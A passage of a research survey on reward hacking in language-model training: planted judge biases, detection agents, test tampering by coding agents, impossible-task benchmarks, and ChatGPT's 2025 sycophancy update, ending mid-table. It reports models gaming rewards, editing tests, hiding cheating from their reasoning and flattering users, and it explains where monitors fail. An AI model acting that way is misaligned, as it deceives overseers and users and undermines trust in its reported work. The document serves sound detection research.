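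Criteria that reward answers for including things made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and answers became almost three times as long.

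Adding content creates more opportunities for error. Answers that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims than other answers to the same prompt, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rubrics that put more weight on errors would prevent the decline.

The size of the effect depends partly on the judging instructions. The researchers told models judging without a rubric to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes the judges more likely to reject long answers. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench, where errors and unwanted content account for 22.5% of the rubrics' weight. Judges without the rubric preferred the starting model there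 on about 57% of the prompts with a clear winner.

Rubrics can also miss overall quality when human experts apply them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 when lawyers compared documents directly and 0.150 when they scored them with rubrics. Direct comparison also took less than half the time. The intended levels came from different prompts to the model, so they only approximate quality.

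This suggests an inexpensive additional check for developers, in which reviewers who can't see the rubric compare the policy's answers with the starting model's at a few checkpoints. If reviewers increasingly prefer the starting model while the rubric score rises, the rubric probably omits something important. Tracking length alone is less reliable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that one kind of rubric-based training shortened medical answers from 683 to 364 tokens, but notes that this doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

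### A cheaper protocol with two judges

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitored training with just one outside judge. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token, both graded the policy's answers to prompts from a separate benchmark. Claude's score served as the gold reward.

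In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose at first. The gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold reward fell by about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The alarm uses the directions of the two curves rather than the distance between them, because a constant bias in either judge can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

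A bias in the stronger judge could lower the gold reward without any loss of quality if its effect grew during training, for example if the judge disliked a format that the policy used more and more. To check for this, the researchers examined how the answers had changed. Late in training, the policy relied heavily on repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. These changes support the view that quality had declined.

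The paper's remedy is to remove a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best gold reward | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best gold reward | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
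|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In medicine, the best checkpoints were about equally good with and without dropout. Dropout mainly helped later in training, when it reduced the fall in gold reward. It therefore limits the harm from stopping late but adds little for a developer who stops at the right time. The medical improvement of up to 2 points is also uncertain because most settings had only one run. The only repeated setting, which used a smaller policy, averaged 23.1 in one run and 26.2 in the other. The science improvement of 7 points is harder to attribute to chance.

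### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimization

When developers use a signal to pick a checkpoint, they optimize for it, even if training never uses it. This optimization is mild, since picking the best of ten checkpoints is comparable to best-of-10 sampling, which has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats. But it still favours checkpoints whose scores on the signal are too high.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of random noise. If there are K candidates, the winner's measured advantage overstates its true advantage by an average of

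(1 − h) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, κ is about 1.54.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each answers a different set of 500 questions and gets about half right. *What Broke & Why* gives a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points for a test of this size, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear about 3.4 points better than average by chance. Using the same questions for every checkpoint would reduce this gap, because some of the noise would affect all of them equally.

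The choice of checkpoint can noticeably change published results. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed step added 1.7 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain may be real, because a model's performance does rise and fall during training, but finding out how much requires a test on fresh questions.

Fresh questions remove the advantage gained from random noise but not errors that the judge makes consistently, so the final evaluation also needs a different judge. Developers can use the self-internalization gap to choose a checkpoint and save the panel for the final test.

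*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ranking checkpoints by their average training reward on the samples where the model was least certain. This takes even less work because it requires no extra evaluation, and it may help when training is unstable. But the training reward is still a proxy, so if the judge rewards a shortcut on those samples, the method will favour the checkpoint that uses it most.

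## Judges with planted biases, and an agent that reads the training logs

The judges in the medical and science runs made several kinds of mistake, so it was hard to tell when the policy began to exploit any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by adding one known bias to an LLM judge before training starts. The researchers can then identify when the policy starts exploiting that bias, and check whether a detector given no information about the bias finds the same starting point. Their testbed is called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

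### Planting a bias

CHERRL has two judges. One scores an answer against the rubric as usual, and the other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The proxy reward combines them:

biased score = clean score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5, or half the full range of the clean score.

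If the planted bias rewards self-praise, an answer with a clean score of 0.4 can receive 0.9 by ending with a claim that it meets every requirement. An answer with a clean score of 0.7 and no such claim still receives 0.7. Training uses only the biased score, so GRPO favours the worse answer.

The researchers planted four biases, one per run:

- lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"
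- tone: blessings and warm closing remarks
- self-praise: statements that the answer is good or complies with the request
- format: a fixed three-part structure

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bias on two datasets, for a total of eight runs. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench supplies medical questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, acted as both judges.

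The clean judge can also be wrong. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps by hand, and the clean scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. A check this small can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on 15 code directories until it agreed with people 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed with them only 51.9% of the time. Errors in the clean judge affect CHERRL's dates less than they affect its quality measurements, because the clean score cancels out when the researchers subtract it from the biased score.

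### Dating the onset

The onset is the first step at which two conditions hold together. One concerns the average gap between the biased and clean scores. Only the bonus separates the two scores, so

gap = α × share of outputs that earn the bonus

With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the outputs earn the bonus.

For the other condition, text-matching rules count how many of the outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99 visibly contain the shortcut. The researchers average both signals over five steps to reduce noise.

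Any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried twelve pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shortcut shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most common result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as the range.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Reference onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
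| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | | |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | | |

Most of the ranges are narrow, but in the VerInstruct format run, changing only the thresholds moves the onset by up to 142 steps, because the three-part structure spread gradually.

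The second condition may add little to the first. An answer that earns the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while any other answer needs 0.99. If 20% of outputs contain the shortcut, half of these have a clean score of at least 0.49, and 5% of the outputs without it reach 0.99, the shortcut appears in 71% of the high-scoring group, far above any of the thresholds.

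Neither condition requires quality to fall. The clean score did level off or decline in the six hacked runs, but the reference onset marks when exploitation became common, not when quality began to fall. The time between a detector's alarm and the reference onset therefore doesn't measure how early the detector warns of a loss in quality.

Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four runs, without knowing which step each came from. Pairs of labellers gave the same label 85% of the time. People can evidently recognize these shortcuts consistently, though this agreement doesn't confirm when the shortcuts began.

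The researchers suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the features were too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to discover them in time. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes. If one answer in 1,000 has the feature, a group of eight includes one less than 1% of the time. A flaw in a judge could therefore be harmless in one run but lead to hacking in a longer one.

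### Why some biases surface sooner

The researchers suspected that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds are the number of answers with the feature divided by the number without it. The table shows two invented cases.

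| Feature | Successful answers with it | Unsuccessful answers with it | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.25 and 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Self-praise | 10 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 0.11 and 0.20 | 0.54 |

The friendly closing appears more often in good answers, so when training makes good answers more probable, it also makes the closing more probable and gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise appears more often in poor answers, so the pressure to do the task well pushes its probability down at first.

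Within each dataset, runs with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Across all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83 rather than −1 because the VerInstruct lexical run had the highest odds ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

The result comes from only six runs, and it looks less secure in a further experiment with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The paper reports that the pattern held for every bonus size, but its figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench lexical bias had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format bias (0.79 against 0.88) but a much earlier onset (step 133 against step 316). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. Both comparisons are between different datasets, so something other than the odds ratio may explain the reversals.

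One such factor is how hard the feature is to produce. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical bias, 99% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format. The format bias also spread slowly once the policy had found it, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the size of the bonus. The HealthBench lexical bias went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with the standard bonus, so a developer who read outputs every 20 steps could miss the whole transition. A larger policy might find the three-part format easy, so these speeds may not carry over to other models.

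### What the hacking did to benchmark scores

For each dataset, the researchers also trained a policy without a planted bias, and they compared all the policies on benchmarks. IFBench tests instruction following, the skill that VerInstruct trains. Arena-Hard is a general chat benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Training data | Judge's planted bias | Score on the trained skill | Arena-Hard |
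|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | 31.7 (IFBench) | 10.3 |
| VerInstruct | None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Before training | 42.8 (HealthBench) | 10.3 |
| HealthBench | None | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
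| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Every hacked policy did worse on the trained skill than the policy trained without a planted bias. Arena-Hard scores would often not have shown this. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct lost 8 points on IFBench but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than before training. The researchers think the model judging Arena-Hard may share some of the planted preferences.

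Scores on a benchmark that measures the right skill can rise even when the judge used in training is biased. With the lexical bias, the HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 44.4, which a developer would probably read as modest progress. The developer could see the shortfall only by comparing this with the unbiased run, which reached 47.4, and outside an experiment nobody has an unbiased judge to train against.

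### An agent that reads the logs

The same paper introduces the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching training records. It receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics, step numbers and biased scores. It does not receive the clean scores, the bonuses or any description of the planted bias. Its search usually goes like this:

1. It samples outputs from early and late checkpoints and looks for differences.
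2. It proposes a shortcut that could explain them.
3. It counts the shortcut at several steps, writing its own Python code where necessary.
4. It narrows down the interval in which the count rises.
5. It reads high-scoring outputs near that point and reports an onset with evidence, or ends without an alert if no explanation holds up.

Narrowing is efficient when the shortcut spreads steadily. Halving an interval of 640 steps six times leaves 10 steps to inspect closely.

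In one search of the HealthBench lexical run, the agent found that late answers tended to close with "feel free". It counted the phrase across training, checked the steps around the rise in its use one by one, and reported step 91, which matches the reference onset. An exploratory version with a different language model compared only the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run. It detected the hacking but dated the onset to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. RHDA made similar mistakes in several runs when it was limited to very few tool calls.

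### How close the detectors came

The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same files, and with two simpler monitors. These monitors judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three outputs from each. Both could read the policy's written reasoning as well as its answers, and one also received the biased scores.

The table shows each detector's total error over the six hacked runs, measured first from the reference onset and then from the nearest edge of its range.

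| Detector | Runs missed | Total error from onset (steps) | Total error from range (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 | 217, over three runs | 172, over three runs |
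| Step-by-step monitor with scores | 3 | 300, over three runs | 255, over three runs |

The better version of RHDA was off by 20 steps per run on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where the onset itself is vague. Guessing the same onset step for all six runs would have given a total error of at least 964 steps, or about 161 per run, so the agent clearly extracted information from the logs.

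It is less clear how much RHDA's special procedure helps. With the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, the general agent had a total error of 198 steps, but 104 of these came from the VerInstruct lexical run. On the other five runs its total was 94, slightly better than RHDA's 104. The general agents were also prone to large individual mistakes. Claude Code with Haiku dated self-praise in the HealthBench run about 300 steps too early because it mistook an increase in length for the hack.

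### Why comparison over time helps

Both step-by-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. Medical answers normally can end by inviting further questions, so this closing isn't suspicious in a single answer. The problem is visible only when early and late answers are compared, because the closing appears in a few of the early ones and most of the late ones. Access to the scores did not help the second monitor, since a high score for a polite answer isn't suspicious either.

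These monitors read 48 outputs per run and used about 0.1 million tokens, against RHDA's 1.7 million, which may explain some of the difference in results. But RHDA cost only about 5 cents per run. The general agents, which could also compare checkpoints, detected hacking in every run.

As with outliers in a chat model's activity, a feature that spreads may be an improvement. To tell whether it is, the agent has to rely on outside information, which in this method is the rubric and its language model's own judgment of what makes a good answer.

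The researchers tested RHDA only on the six hacked runs, so the evaluation doesn't measure how often the agent mistakes an improvement for a hack. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have missed nothing. Testing RHDA on the two runs without hacking would have been a natural way to check for false alarms.

RHDA also worked in hindsight, so it could find a shortcut in the final checkpoints, where it was obvious, and trace it backwards. It estimated an onset at step 454 when the true onset was step 460, but this does not mean that it would have detected the shortcut that early during training.

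RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the self-praise in the HealthBench run to within one step but wrongly described it as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that description would have fixed the wrong part of the judge. Each CHERRL run had only one planted bias, and diagnosis is likely to be harder when a judge has several that the policy starts exploiting at different times.

Some developers already read logs during real training runs. *SearchArt* (2026) describes an automated audit of a search agent's rollouts. Its developers considered a fixed list of rules impractical because the policy's behaviour keeps changing, so they add newly discovered hacks to the auditor's instructions after each experiment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The auditors search for known tricks and for large clusters of sessions with exactly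 the same score, which usually mean the policy has found a constant answer that earns partial credit. They also reconstruct the work behind the three best sessions in each training environment.

These audits have no planted bias to check against. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the share of rollouts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout training. Every confirmed hack received zero reward, which discourages the hacks that the grader can recognize. Hacks that the grader misses still earn reward and are not counted in that share.

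### Changing the form to test the score

Counting a feature shows that it has spread, but not that the judge rewards it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes a more direct check, a stress test that changes an output's form, keeps its content and scores it again. If the score reflects the content, it should stay about the same.

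Under CHERRL's reward equation, a developer could in principle use such a test to measure the gap between the biased and clean scores without a clean judge. In the earlier example, deleting the self-praise from the mediocre answer lowers its biased score from 0.9 to 0.4, while the better answer stays at 0.7 because it contains no praise. If 30% of the outputs at some step contain self-praise, deleting it lowers the average score by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which equals the gap between the average biased and clean scores.

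To do so, the developer would need to know what to delete, and an agent like RHDA could suggest candidates. The edit must also leave the answer's real quality unchanged. For example, turning a numbered list of emergency steps into a dense paragraph may lower the score because the answer has become harder to use. Changing the form also wouldn't remove a false claim stated in plain words.

The published figures are weak evidence of how well stress tests work. Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacked episodes caught) on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and other reinforcement learning environments. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the paper's first version, already gave the same two figures in July 2025 for six detectors, none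 of which changed an output's form and scored it again. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so a developer who can't measure the true objective couldn't run them.

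## Coding models that tamper with their tests

Developers usually score a model's code by running tests, which are short programs that call the new code and check its output. Passing the tests is only a proxy for working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes coding agents that write the expected answers into their programs or exploit the tests.

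Many of these cheats leave a clear trace, unlike a vague or misleading medical answer. If a model overwrites a test, for example, comparing the file before and after will reveal the change. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating in code: running held-out tests, asking an LLM judge, and checking for edits to the test files. It checked the results against human review. The judge worked very well in clear-cut cases, and held-out tests added little.

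Developers can therefore count cheats during training, which gives them a more direct signal than length or entropy.

### Two loopholes and three labels

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used such counts to forecast when cheating would take over a training run. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, and left one of two loopholes open:

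- **Overwrite.** The prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't show it. If the model writes its own function with the same name, passing that function's tests is enough.
- **Lazy.** The prompt shows a few example tests, and passing those is enough.

An answer earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the full tests or the loophole's weaker check. A successful cheat therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

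The detector labels each answer as correct, hacking or other. With the overwrite loophole, an answer counts as hacking if it passes its own tests but fails the full ones. Even an answer with a working solution counts as hacking if its tests are clearly defective, for instance because they accept a program that always returns 0.

With the lazy loophole, an answer counts as hacking only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. This rule can miss obvious cheats. One answer in the paper returns 0 when the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged. That output is correct for every prime, so the answer would count as "other" rather than hacking if even one of those tests used a prime.

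### When half of the rollouts cheat

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts contain hacking. This rule is simpler than the one for planted biases, which needed a clean score for comparison, but it places the onset late. If 2%, 10%, 35% and 60% of rollouts contain hacking at steps 50, 60, 70 and 80, the onset is step 80, even though 10% already contained hacking at step 60.

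How often a model cheated before training did not determine when it reached the onset. Some models that cheated more often before training took much longer to reach it, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

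One possible reason is that, under the GRPO formula, a cheat's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, as these groups of four show. The failed answers compile but pass neither check.

| Answers to one problem | Rewards | Advantage of the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cheat, 3 failures | 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 1 cheat, 2 correct, 1 failure | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 cheat, 3 correct | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0 |

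Training reinforces a cheat most strongly on problems that the model can't solve. This may explain why cheating began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the cheats.

The onset also came earlier with more rollouts per problem, probably because a larger group is more likely to include a rare cheat. If one answer in 200 is a cheat, a group of 16 has about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 27% chance.

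### Forecasting the onset before a run

SimHack simulates a training run without training a model. For each problem, it stores three probabilities, one for each category of answer. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick the problems that the recipe schedules next.
2. Draw a category at random for each rollout, using the stored probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the current batch.

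The update multiplies each probability by one number, adds another, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplier strengthens or weakens an existing tendency. The added number lets cheating on one problem make cheating more likely on others. Both numbers depend on which answers the simulation has just drawn and how their rewards compare within each group.

Suppose a problem has probabilities of 0.30 for correct, 0.02 for hacking and 0.68 for other. If the update multiplies the hacking probability by 1.5 and adds 0.01, it becomes 0.04, or 0.039 after rescaling. The chance of hacking has almost doubled in one step. (The actual program makes the equivalent change to the logarithms of the odds.)

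SimHack estimates the size of these effects from real runs. The full dataset contains 325 runs and more than 19.3 million rollouts. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then forecast the onset for the larger model under eight recipes. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with real runs they had not used to fit the simulator. As a baseline, they estimated each onset from five real runs of the same recipe.

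| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

If the real median onset were step 100, an error of 11.3% would put the forecast off by about 11 steps. The simulator can be more accurate than five real runs because the onset varies considerably between runs of the same recipe, which makes the median of five runs noisy.

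Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts, in which case the researchers set the onset to the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

A cautious developer may care more about the early end of the range, such as the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset. SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs at forecasting this step, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

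The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. But SimHack also needs the starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers. That is roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model produces, although sampling takes less computation per answer than training. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who wants to compare many recipes for the same starting model.

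Deng and colleagues used it this way to choose an order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand and trained on the four with the most promising forecasts. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four standard orders. Accuracy before the onset, counting only correct answers without cheating, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They did not report real runs for the rejected designs, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from the forecasts rather than the designs themselves.

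SimHack forecasts only the kinds of cheating that its detector recognizes. If a model found a new trick that also passed the full tests, the detector would label those answers correct, and a simulator fitted to such runs would forecast healthy training. The experiments used known loopholes and the same pool of problems throughout.

A detector can lose accuracy when its output is used in the reward, which gives forecasting one advantage over penalizing detected cheats.

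### How early the model can earn the reward

Developers can also look for cheating in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning, and that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, proposed a test called TRACE that doesn't rely on what the reasoning says. It assumes that cheating takes less work than solving the task, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward before it has done much reasoning. The test has four steps:

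1. Record the model's full reasoning on a problem.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points and make the model answer immediately each time.
3. Calculate the average reward at each point.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning that the model had written, and measure the area under the curve.

The table shows two invented answers that both earn full reward in the end.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
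|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, problem solved | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reward, answer copied | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The alarm threshold is the average area for the model before reinforcement learning. If that were 0.35, TRACE would flag only the second answer. Unlike the activation monitor, TRACE doesn't need examples of hacking or access to the network's hidden states.

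The researchers planted two kinds of loophole. Some prompts gave away the answer, disguised in mathematics as the problem's ID number. In other runs, a faulty checker accepted any negative number in mathematics, or any program containing the word "else" in coding. To find out which answers were cheats, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or scored the model's answer again with a sound checker.

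TRACE detected cheating better than language models that read the reasoning for signs of it. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. When only a quarter or half of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

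TRACE scores rose sharply when a model began to cheat and stayed flat in runs without loopholes. KL divergence and reasoning length changed in much the same way in both kinds of run, so neither would have revealed the cheating.

TRACE can also raise false alarms. If a model reaches the right answer after 30% of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the area is about 0.7 even though the model didn't cheat. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems known to have no loopholes and adjusting the threshold. The method is unsuitable for questions that need little reasoning, and it becomes less sensitive if the starting model already cheats. One small coding model stopped writing any reasoning when it cheated, so the researchers could not apply TRACE to it.

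In one experiment, the leaked answer was given as a calculation of up to three steps, so models had to work it out to cheat. They took longer to exploit the leak, but eventually earned almost full reward. They also tended to write out the calculation, which made the cheating easier for a monitor to spot by reading their reasoning. The two approaches may therefore complement each other.

Wang and colleagues also report using TRACE to discover a loophole. They divided answers into two groups by score and asked a language model to explain the difference. The model identified the leaked answers. However, their prompt had already told it that cheating cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so the experiment shows that the scores separate the groups, but not that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

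### Impossible tasks

Another approach is to give the model tasks it can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions.

In one task, the model must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is 2 (12 and 18). The altered test passes only if the function returns 3, so a correct program fails.

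The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in open-source software. The researchers made two versions of each task. One changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they removed any altered test that the original correct solution or an empty solution could pass. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

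The models' instructions were to follow the written description and to stop and report any faulty tests. Even so, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%, or three tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned its expected result.

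These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, letting the model end the task by asking for human help reduced it from 54% to 9%. A low rate under strict instructions therefore doesn't show that a model will behave well under looser ones.

Impossible tasks are also useful for testing other detectors, because researchers know that every passing answer broke the rules. Language models that read records of the agents' work caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, one of these models accepted an agent's claim that its code preserved compatibility with older software.

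Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, but a developer could run the same tasks on successive checkpoints, as long as the tasks are kept out of training and the instructions and tools stay the same. If the true rate is about 10%, a change of one or two percentage points on 349 tasks could easily be noise.

A rising pass rate on impossible tests would point to cheating rather than progress, because better code still fails them. But a low pass rate on these tests doesn't rule out cheating on ordinary tasks, where weak tests may be easier to cheat.

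### Cheating rates of finished models

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced a public set of benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. It reported the lowest rates for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, between 0.7% and 9.5% for the five it named. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for individual models:

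| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating, such as 0.8% of opportunities, can matter. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

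Each of these figures describes a finished model at a single point, so they do not measure over-optimization during training. A model with a rate of 4% may have cheated at that rate from the start, or it may have reached 30% before later training brought the rate down. The rates also don't show whether the models' legitimate work was getting better or worse during training. To find out, a developer would have to run the same scenarios on saved checkpoints and compare the results with a separate measure of code quality.

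## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2025–2026

Changes in how a chatbot talks to people are harder to identify than cheating by editing tests, which leaves a record. OpenAI has published accounts of two such changes in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update caused the chatbot to flatter its users. From November 2025, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases, a training reward was at least partly responsible, and people noticed the problem before any automatic measure detected it.

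### How approval entered the reward

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

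Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.60, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination caused the flattery. In the example, two changes that each shift 20% of the weight towards approval would look harmless separately, but together they would make flattery the winning strategy.

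### What the checks showed before launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their reporting and OpenAI's account together give a fairly complete picture of the evidence at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
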